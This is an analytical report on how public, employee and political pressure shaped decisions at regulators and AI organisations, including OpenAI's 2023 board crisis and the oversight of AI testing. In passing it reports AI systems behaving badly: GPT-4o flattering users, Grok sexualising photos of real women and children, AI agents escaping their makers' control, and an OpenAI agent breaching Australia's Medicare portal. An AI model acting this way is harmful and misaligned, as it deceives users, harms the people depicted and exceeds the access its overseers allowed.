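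The total depends on several assumptions. Valuing each life at $3 million reduces it to $6.4 billion. Estimating pollution from nearby air monitors instead of the plants' reported emissions halves the cost of the deaths. The version that Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022, which uses data up to 2019, gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

The risk of an accident appears too low to justify such a cost. At $12 billion a year, the exit would cost about $250 billion over the 21 years to 2032. A Fukushima-sized accident might cost $750 billion, so the exit would pay for itself only if Germany had about a one in three chance of such an accident in that period. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate of a 50% chance of at least one accident that large somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, which implies a chance of at most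 1% over the 21 years. Even if the exit cost €3 billion a year, the chance would have to be roughly one in ten for it to pay for itself.

Other estimates of the deaths differ widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000.

Defenders of the exit make several arguments. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) argues that nuclear power is too expensive compared with wind and solar. That is a good argument against new reactors, but Germany had already paid for its old ones, which cost little to run. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) trace the growth of German wind, solar and biomass power to a law from about 2002 that planned a slower nuclear exit. But when Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the 2011 closures had also sped up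 investment in renewables, their estimate of the exit's annual cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

The democratic argument for the nuclear exit is harder to answer. The former minister Peter Altmaier calls the exit a necessary response to public feeling, according to Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026). In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported it. How much to give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe depends partly on values, and a public may reasonably fear one huge accident more than the same number of deaths spread over many years. But voters can weigh the two risks only if they know about both, and Deschenes points out in *Out of phase* (2022) that it is difficult to trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

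Support has since fallen. In a 2023 YouGov poll, only 26% clearly approved of a complete nuclear exit (oEnergetice.cz, *German chancellor*). Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the exit a serious strategic mistake, but said in March 2026 that it was irreversible (Brussels Signal, *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree*, 2026). Germany's environment minister still defends the exit, saying it has made the country much safer.

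Germany might have incurred some of these costs even without the rush in 2011, because a government in 2000 had already planned to close every reactor by about 2022. The 2011 process was poor after the shutdown, when the oldest reactors were off for three months and nobody needed an immediate answer. The government's technical experts gave it no specific reason to close those reactors permanently, and it could have considered upgrading them and closing coal plants first.

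### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of COVID-19. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved (Ofqual, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, 2020). The most contentious grades were for A levels, which students take at about 18 and which decide most university places.

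Teachers submitted a grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. Their grades were much higher overall than the previous year's results. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), sent to schools in July, presented a statistical model as the critical tool for maintaining standards.

For a large class, the model started with the grades the school's students had achieved in the same subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them if the new class had done better or worse in earlier exams than those students had. It then assigned the resulting grades to the new students in the order their teachers had ranked them, without using the grades the teachers had proposed.

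Suppose 10% of a school's biology students usually got an A and 5% failed. In a new class of 20 with typical earlier results, the top two students would get an A and the lowest-ranked student would fail. The student ranked third couldn't get an A, however good she was, and the lowest-ranked student would fail even if the teacher had expected him to pass comfortably.

This method doesn't work for a class of four, because a few past results are a poor guide to how the next few students will do. Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020) included a separate step for small classes. Students in classes of about five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, and those in classes of up to about 15 got grades that combined the two methods. Teachers' grades were more generous, so small classes gained, and private schools have more small classes. The share of grades at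 A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools but by only 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools.

Ofqual had warning of problems with its grading model. In its own tests on 2019 results, the model predicted the right A-level grade only about 60% of the time. A parliamentary committee raised concerns about fairness in July. Scotland dropped a similar system on 11 August, two days before English students got their results.

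On 13 August 2020, students learned that Ofqual's grading model had lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had submitted. They protested outside the education department and told reporters about offers they had lost. Over the weekend, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, ruled out a change, and Ofqual published rules for appeals and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August the government gave in, and students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

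The protesters were right that the model was flawed, because a student's grade depended on how other students at the same school had done in earlier years. Ofqual had concentrated on keeping national results close to those of 2019, and the model did that well. The students' stories revealed problems with individual grades that did not show up in the averages, and the government had no workable way to correct those grades before universities filled their places.

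The teacher-based grades that replaced the model's had their own problems. About 38% of A-level grades in England were A or above, compared with about 25% in 2019 and 28% under the model. Students whose teachers had graded strictly were at a disadvantage to those whose teachers had graded generously. More students qualified for their first-choice universities than those universities had planned for. The government lifted its limits on student numbers, but some students still had to wait a year. The share of top grades rose again in 2021, when teachers again decided the results, and returned to roughly its 2019 level only in 2023.

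Dropping the model was probably still the better choice in August, because the only other complete set of grades was the one from teachers. Better options had existed in the spring. Ofqual's chair later told a parliamentary committee that its first advice had been to hold socially distanced exams. Ofqual could also have prepared a fast appeal for students whose calculated grade was far below the one their teacher gave them.

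### The AstraZeneca pauses

In early March 2021, European doctors reported blood clots in people who had recently received the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and 17 European Union countries had done so by 16 March, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, said on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Most countries resumed using it within days.

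The EMA initially had 30 reports of clots among about 5 million recipients, no more than it would expect in the general population. But that total combined common clots with a very rare kind, so it could hide an increase in the rare kind. Germany's vaccine regulator had seven reports of clots in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million recipients, compared with about one expected. The probability of seeing seven or more by chance was less than one in 1,000. In April the EMA reported a possible link between the vaccine and unusual clots with low blood platelets, which it estimated at about one case per 100,000 recipients. Many countries then restricted the vaccine to older people, who faced a much greater danger from COVID-19.

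So Germany had a good reason to pause, but some other countries had less evidence of their own. The head of Italy's medicines agency said his country's suspension was political and came because Germany, France and others had stopped. In these cases the pressure came as much from other governments as from the public, because a government that kept vaccinating after its neighbours had paused would have taken all the blame for the next death.

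Many experts feared that pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine would damage confidence in vaccines. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared changes in vaccination in 19 countries that paused with changes in nine that did not. This method removes fixed differences between countries, and the study also accounted for vaccine supply. After a pause, the share of adults with a first dose was 0.5 percentage points lower and the share with both doses was 1.5 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

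The study doesn't show that the pause was harmless. Its reported significance level implies a margin of error of about six points either way for first doses, so it could have missed a sizeable loss. People in the other nine countries also saw the news, and Jain and Lorgelly excluded Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine.

Confidence in this vaccine probably fell. According to a YouGov poll, more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy thought it unsafe than safe during the week of the pauses. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites an Italian study that found the suspension led people to choose the Pfizer vaccine instead, especially in regions where people searched online for side effects more often. Vaccination continued partly because people had this alternative.

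A pause of about a week was defensible given what regulators knew, at least where other vaccines were available. It gave the EMA time to examine the cases, and doctors learned what to look for. It also delayed doses by a week while COVID-19 was spreading, and Jain and Lorgelly did not estimate how many infections or deaths that caused.

### A vaccine standard that held

In autumn 2020, the FDA faced pressure to move faster. It wanted companies to follow participants in vaccine trials for a median of two months after their last dose before seeking emergency authorisation. It also asked for safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people and at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group, according to PharmTech's *Industry backs clear FDA standards* (2020).

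The two-month rule made authorisation before the November presidential election unlikely, and the White House held up its publication. On 6 October the FDA put the same advice in briefing papers for its outside advisory committee, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). The FDA issued the formal guidance later that day. President Trump called it "just another political hit job", according to AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020).

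The White House's argument had some merit, because a delay could lead to more deaths. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the safety data. More than 1,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19, so those 11 days mattered, although the first doses were scarce and could not have prevented most of the deaths that followed.

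The FDA also had good reasons to wait. It was about to offer a new vaccine to hundreds of millions of healthy people. Two of its officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that public confidence would depend on rigorous standards, including the length of follow-up. The pressure came with no new evidence that a shorter follow-up would be safe enough.

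The FDA set the two-month rule before anyone knew which vaccines worked. That made the rule easier to defend, because nobody could say the agency had chosen it to block a particular product. The drug industry also supported it. But a trial can follow such a rule and still miss rare side effects. One like the AstraZeneca clots, with one case per 100,000 recipients, would probably not appear among 20,000 vaccinated people in a trial.

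### AIDS activists at the FDA

On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters near Washington. The activist group ACT UP had organised the protest because people with AIDS were dying while the agency took years to approve drugs. Eight days later the FDA announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening illnesses, but it had started work on them before the protest.

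The larger changes took years, and the activists' expertise mattered as much as their numbers. A chemist, Iris Long, taught members of ACT UP how drug trials worked. They read trial protocols, wrote their own proposals and eventually joined the committees that planned government research. One of their proposals, the "parallel track", would let patients who couldn't join a trial take a promising drug while the trial continued. In 1989 the government's leading AIDS researcher, Anthony Fauci, endorsed the idea, and patients began receiving the drug ddI this way two years before its approval.

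The sociologist Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how AIDS activists won credibility with scientists by learning their language. The activists also knew things about the trials that the scientists did not. For example, patients in strict placebo trials were sharing their pills or secretly taking other drugs, which made the results less reliable. Trials with rules that patients were willing to follow could therefore be kinder and give more reliable results.

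Faster access meant that doctors had to prescribe drugs with less evidence about whether they worked. In 1993 a large trial found that starting the drug AZT before symptoms appeared gave no lasting benefit. Some of the same activists had learned how to judge the evidence, and by 1994 they were in the Treatment Action Group. That year they asked the FDA not to rush approval of another drug, saquinavir, without a larger trial, even though this meant waiting longer.

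### When pressure helped

The cases differ most in what the pressure added to the evidence.

| Case | What the pressure added | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| German reactors, 2011 | Strong public values, but little about the safety of German reactors | More coal pollution and deaths, and a lower risk of a nuclear accident |
| English exam grades, 2020 | Individual cases that national averages had hidden | Relief for students with unfairly low grades, and a sharp rise in top grades |
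| AstraZeneca vaccine, 2021 | Little beyond the clot reports, which were real evidence | A short delay, and no clear fall in overall vaccination |
| FDA vaccine standard, 2020 | Nothing new about safety | The FDA kept its standard, at the cost of a short delay |
| AIDS drugs, from 1988 | Patients' knowledge of trials and workable proposals | Earlier access to drugs, with less evidence about them |

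Pressure helped most when it brought facts or options that the authority lacked. It did harm, or would have, when it only gave the people in charge more to lose by waiting. This fits the pandering model, in which a penalty for defying the public changes the decision without improving the evidence.

Waiting can also harm the public. English students were losing university places by the day, and people with AIDS were dying without treatment. In Germany, by contrast, the harm from waiting after the temporary shutdown was mainly political. An official under pressure should probably wait another week if the delay would mostly harm herself or her minister.

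Five famous cases can't show how often quick reversals go wrong. Journalists and researchers keep returning to decisions with dramatic results, while a three-day product suspension that a regulator quietly lifts is soon forgotten. Suppose 10 of 100 hasty reversals turn out badly and all 10 become famous, but only 10 of the other 90 become famous. Half of the famous reversals would then be failures, five times the true rate. Cases in which officials held firm and were wrong may also be missing, especially if the harm was gradual. A fairer sample would include every emergency suspension that a regulator considered over ten years.

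## Pressure on AI companies and AI oversight bodies so far

Most AI oversight bodies are less than ten years old, so there are few cases, and again the famous ones may not be typical. The pressure came from the public in some cases and in others from employees, investors or the White House, who can usually do a board or an agency more damage than members of the public online can.

### Google's ethics council

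On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher and a retired diplomat. Google planned for them to meet four times that year, discuss subjects such as facial recognition, and publish a summary.

The privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on 30 March. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reports that on 1 April employees circulated a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, because of her comments about transgender people and immigration. James was president of the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed, according to Common Dreams (2019). Google closed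 the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting.

The petitioners had a reasonable objection, because the council would advise on fairness and they thought James had shown that she would not treat some of the affected people fairly. But a council that advises on contested values also needs members who disagree, and many Americans shared James's views. The number of signatures couldn't settle whether she should serve, since about 2.5% of Google's roughly 100,000 employees signed and nobody surveyed the rest.

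Google could have kept James and explained why, replaced her, or published criteria for choosing members and started again. In a note added to Walker's announcement, Google gave only one reason for closing the council, that it could not work as intended "in the current environment", and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The closure ended the argument about James but also removed the six other remaining advisers, most of whom the petition had not mentioned. The loss was probably small, because the council had no power to stop a product.

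### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board had much more power than Google's council. It was the board of a nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote on its members. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified in 2026 that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

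| November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 | Four directors sign Altman's dismissal and name Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive |
| Friday 17 | The board announces the decision and says Altman was "not consistently candid" with it |
| Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 | Investors and executives press for his return; the board refuses and replaces Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear |
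| Monday 20 | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman and the staff; most employees threaten to leave, and one of the four directors joins them |
| Tuesday 21 | The company announces that Altman will return under a mostly new board |

The directors acted on long-standing concerns about Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he prepared a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Another director, Helen Toner, testified that the decision had no single cause and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). Altman told the same court that he was an honest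 and trustworthy businessman.

### What the board left unsaid

The public and the staff heard almost none of this at the time. On Sunday the board issued a second statement, which accused Altman of a lack of transparency but gave no examples. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes how conspiracy theories spread on social media in the absence of a fuller explanation. According to McCauley's testimony, the directors heard that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

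The directors had some reason to say little, because much of their evidence came from people who still worked at the company and could have been exposed if the directors had named incidents. Toner later said that employees who had terrible experiences with Altman were afraid to speak in case he stayed in power, according to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*.

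Murati's position shows how fragile this arrangement was. She had passed screenshots and complaints to Sutskever, and Toner testified that the two executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own. After Altman's removal, Murati worked for his return. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, and hers was the first signature on the staff letter. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that her complaints had been entirely about management. In June 2026 she said she had acted because the company was in danger of falling apart.

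The board needed Murati's public support for a decision that rested partly on her private evidence, but had not secured that support beforehand. This counts as a missing contingency plan on Janis's list of decision-making defects. The remaining directors did not discuss a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company, until after the dismissal, when they had only days to consider it.

### The staff letter and the investors

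More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of Murati's remarks at a Bloomberg conference. That is over 90% of the staff, so the doubts about self-selected crowds mostly don't apply. The meaning of the signatures is less certain, because colleagues could see who had signed, and anyone who thought Altman would return had a reason to sign. Each new signature also made his return more likely, which gave others more reason to sign, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

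Money also mattered, because investors were about to buy shares from employees at a valuation of around $86 billion, and OpenAI's collapse would have ended the sale. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied the company's computing power, made employees' threat to leave believable by offering to hire them all. Investors therefore had great influence over the board, even though they could not vote its members out.

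The directors also came under personal pressure. Toner said a company lawyer had told them they could be in breach of their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart, and she accused the company of an "intimidation tactic" (Fortune, 2023). A lawyer may properly warn a board about liability, but Toner thought the advice ignored the nonprofit's mission, which came before the survival of the business.

Sutskever changed sides on Monday and signed the letter. He testified that he wanted to stop the company from being destroyed. He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend, which spared him the abuse and speculation. But it also meant he did not at first know one of the most important facts about the decision, that Microsoft had offered to take in Altman and the staff.

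### Whether the reversal was right

In the pandering model, the harm from defying the public falls on the official, but at OpenAI much of it would have fallen on the organisation, so a careful board had to take it into account. Suppose a director values the company at 100 under a new chief executive, 60 under Altman and 0 if it collapses. She should refuse to reinstate him only while she thinks the chance of collapse is below 40%. According to the staff letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A director who agreed might value a collapse at 30, and should then refuse as long as she thinks the chance of collapse is below about 57%.

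By Monday, most people involved seem to have put the chance of mass resignations above either limit. Nobody knows how many employees would have left, since the threat worked without being carried out. The reversal can still be defended as a response to new evidence about the consequences of dismissing Altman. But the letter contained almost no evidence about whether he had misled the board, and most of its signatories had no way to know.

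The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for the new board. It found that the old directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had dismissed him quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

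The 2026 trial did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman either. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Testimony about Altman's firing supported his case, but it came more than two years after the events, from people with reputations to defend. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground (Fortune, 2026), so no court has ruled on the question.

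Toner and McCauley left the board when Altman returned. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience. In 2024, after the board changed, OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on long-term risks, and Campbell resigned. OpenAI might have closed those teams under the old board too, because it was growing fast and selling more products.

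### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI faced a different sort of campaign on 7 August 2025, when it released its GPT-5 model and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested at once. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day, Altman said that paying customers would get GPT-4o back, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake.

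The protest was useful to OpenAI because it showed that the company had underestimated how much some people depended on GPT-4o. Restoring an old model was also cheap and easy to reverse. But strong attachment to a chatbot can be a sign of harm as well as of quality. That April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Later in August, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company over his conversations with the model. People whom GPT-4o had harmed were unlikely to join a campaign to bring it back, so the volume of messages was skewed towards restoring it.

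On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and on 13 February it removed the model from ChatGPT. Some business customers kept it inside custom chatbots until 3 April. Users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

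By the second decision, users had received notice, fewer of them used the model, newer models offered more control over tone, and OpenAI faced more lawsuits. Any of these changes might explain why the second campaign failed. The second decision was also better prepared, since people had time to save their work and the company had months of figures on who still used GPT-4o.

### Sexualised images from Grok

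Governments had to act faster in January 2026. Around the new year, users of X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day, and that about 23,000 of the total appeared to show children.

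| Authority | First formal step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| India's technology ministry | 2 January | Told X to remove unlawful images, review Grok and report back within 72 hours |
| European Commission | 8 January | Ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok; opened an investigation on 26 January |
| Indonesia | 10 January | Blocked Grok; restored access on 1 February, with conditions |
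| Malaysia | 11 January | Blocked Grok; restored access on 23 January |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | 12 January | Opened an investigation, a week after demanding an explanation |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | Opened an investigation; ordered the company to stop on 16 January |

X limited Grok's image tools to paying customers on 9 January. Around 14 January, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then the company faced anger from users, pressure from several governments and the possible loss of access to whole countries, so outsiders cannot tell which of these persuaded it.

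Acting quickly was easier to justify here than in most of the earlier cases. Anyone could see the images, sexual pictures of children are illegal almost everywhere, and the victims were suffering harm while officials deliberated. The authorities didn't need to know how many images existed before acting, and most had already acted when the estimate of three million was published. The campaign mainly supplied evidence, much of it from the women in the pictures.

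Some orders fitted the problem better than others. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the entire chatbot, including its harmless uses, but lifted the blocks within weeks. The Commission's first order stopped no images, but it placed little burden on X and preserved evidence that the company might otherwise have deleted. Ofcom took longer because British law requires it to investigate before imposing a fine. Like patent examiners, officials in a hurry tended to use whatever their rules made easiest, whether a block or a letter.

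### The US center that tests AI models

The main US body for testing advanced AI has faced most of its pressure from inside the government. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and the center can't block a release, so its influence depends on whether its findings are accurate and who gets to read them.

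In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, but he lasted only four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its AI. The Commerce Department gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying it had decided to go in a different direction while he was still joining.

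The public might reasonably have doubted Burns's judgement as director, because the center tests Anthropic's models and he had recently worked at the company. He could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, as officials with conflicts of interest often do. His career was public knowledge, so the people who approved him either had not checked it or did not object to it. No public campaign demanded his removal, which makes this a clear case of pressure from senior officials.

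His successor, Chris Fall, announced his resignation in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reports that a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who heads the center's parent institute, became acting director. The center still had no permanent head on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

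The Associated Press also found that the center had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the center's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays The Information's report of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. A Commerce official told The Information that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around the time Burns lost the post.

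Some people see advantages in the center being closer to the president. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and the change could bring it more money and attention. An elected administration is also entitled to direct the agencies under it. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry or the White House.

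Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the end of publication is still a problem because outsiders could no longer tell if it did. As Maskin and Tirole's model would predict, a director who can lose the job within days, and whose results stay inside the government, has little to gain from reporting an unwelcome result. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for Congress to make the center permanent in law.

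### Autumn 2026

In early September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that people had used its models to try to develop biological weapons. Both events added to calls for Washington to halt the rapid advance of AI, according to *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would consider slowing down.

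Coxon's warning spread much as Kuran and Sunstein would predict, since one insider's resignation is easier to picture than a technical report. But he had seen things that most of the public had not, so his opinion was some independent evidence, unlike the posts that repeated it. News of AI agents that had escaped their makers' control also caused concern, independently of his warning.

President Trump responded that month by asking leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. News emerged on 5 October of a White House task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

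The task force followed the surge in public concern, which probably helped to create it, though officials may already have been planning something similar. It is too early to judge the decision. Officials could use the four months to collect evidence that nobody has yet assembled. They could also use the time to put off a choice that would anger either the public or the industry, similar to the delays in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none is law.

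In June an AI agent made by OpenAI breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules for AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

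The public and the government could not put pressure on OpenAI during the months of silence because they did not know about the breach. A duty to report such breaches promptly would have let officials investigate while the evidence was fresh and before they had to answer for it in public. The prime minister described the effects as minor, and a government that writes rules in response to one embarrassing breach may concentrate on that kind of breach, just as Uber's emergency fare cap covered New York but not Sydney.

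On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model's behaviour match what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

The delay followed Coxon's resignation and three months of criticism, but the timing alone can't establish a connection. Amodei's denial covers only incidents, not criticism, so the campaign may still have influenced him. A company might announce a pause to reassure the public, or because its engineers had found that their safeguards weren't ready. The practical effect may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous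 AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks of extra security work could still be worthwhile at Anthropic itself.

### Threats against staff

Some opposition to AI companies has become violent. In April 2026 Altman's home in San Francisco was attacked, and in July the Wall Street Journal reported threats against employees of AI companies. Such cases can't show how common threats are, whether they have driven people out of the industry, or whether they have changed any company's decisions.

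Threats of this kind are also hard to interpret as pressure for a particular decision. The person who read out Dr Quick's address in Orange County wanted her to withdraw a mask order, but someone who attacks a chief executive's home may have no demand that the company could meet. Safety researchers face the same danger as other staff, and the threats are most likely to affect who is willing to work on AI and how openly those people talk to outsiders.

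Companies have good reason to tell the police about people who threaten their staff, but some of the monitoring appears to extend well beyond threats. In *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) report on a law enforcement document they obtained, which shows that Philadelphia police scan social media for posts against AI data centers. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about US citizens. As part of this effort, the groups have asked the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure. The request has some basis, since attackers do threaten real infrastructure, but it is dangerous to collect information on everyone who objects to a data center in order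 to find the few who might attack one.

### The Justice Department's warning

In mid-September 2026 Trump posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. About two days later the Justice Department issued a notice about foreign influence. According to Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, the notice required citizens and noncitizens to notify the government if they further a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, or risk prosecution.

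The notice does not identify any protest or mention AI critics as its target. Klippenstein inferred the connection from the president's posts and from letters Republican members of Congress wrote in June. In one letter, Senator Tom Cotton asked the department to investigate whether a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to turn Americans against data centers. The inference is plausible, but a two-day gap between a post and the notice doesn't prove that one led to the other.

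Cotton's concern has some basis in principle. A foreign government could astroturf by secretly paying for a campaign, and the public is entitled to know who is paying. American law on foreign agents generally covers people who act under a foreign government's direction or control. Someone who opposes a data center because of the noise or the electricity bill is not a Chinese agent, even if the Chinese government welcomes the opposition. The civil liberties objection is that a warning about "goals" blurs this difference and could frighten people out of lawful protest.

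The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had raised a related objection in June in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. In that case the government punished a company for refusing its terms, whereas the notice is addressed to individuals, who have less money for lawyers.

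A vague warning can also deprive officials of evidence like the doctors' reports in the hospital case. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and a researcher who has found a serious fault in a model could reasonably worry that speaking at a demonstration would put their visa at risk. Such a warning is less likely to deter people who post anonymous threats, since they are already breaking the law and hiding their names.

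## Protecting decision-makers: security, closed deliberation and independence

An oversight body can limit what the few people who make threats are able to do, and how much its members lose by defying everyone else who writes to them. It can't stop thousands of people from writing, and mostly shouldn't want to. In the pandering example, the harm to the panel from bad press and threats totals 35, more than the 26 it would accept in order to follow its test. If security measures halve the 20 that comes from threats, the total falls to 25 and the panel follows its evidence. Nobody has measured these harms for real officials, but even partial protection could change a close decision.

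### Personal safety

An address confidentiality programme gives its members a substitute address for public records and forwards their post. Washington State started the first American one in 1991 for people escaping domestic violence. In September 2020, three months after Dr Quick resigned as Orange County's health officer, California's governor opened the state's programme to public health officials. These programmes work best for people who join before anyone is looking for them, and do little for an official whose address a data broker already has.

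New Jersey went further after a gunman killed federal judge Esther Salas's son at her home in July 2020. Daniel's Law, named after her son, lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that websites and data brokers remove their home addresses. The law can also hinder reporting. Charles Kratovil, who edits a local news site, found that New Brunswick's police director lived about two hours' drive from the city, which residents might well want to know. In 2025 the state's supreme court ruled that Kratovil could name the town but not publish the street address, which seems a fair compromise because the town was the newsworthy part.

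Few people who send abuse are prosecuted. In its first year, a US Justice Department task force reviewed more than 1,000 messages that election workers had reported as hostile. Only about 11% met the threshold for a federal investigation, and few led to charges. Most abusive messages are lawful. Since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, prosecutors must also show that the sender at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. Reporting is still useful if one trained person collects the messages, because the official no longer has to read them and the police can see whether the same sender is writing to several people. The person collecting the messages also has to pass on the doctors' reports of errors.

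Most advice on protecting officials comes from the experience of police and professional associations rather than from trials. The nearest controlled evidence is from a trial in seven American hospitals, where Judith Arnetz and colleagues randomly assigned 41 units either to carry on as usual or to receive figures on violence in their own unit and draw up a plan to reduce it. After six months, the units with plans had about half the rate of violent incidents of the other units. After two years, their rate of injuries from violence was 63% lower. The trial dealt mainly with patients who attack staff, so its results can't establish how well the method would work against strangers online. But agencies could test their own safety measures with the same kind of randomized trial.

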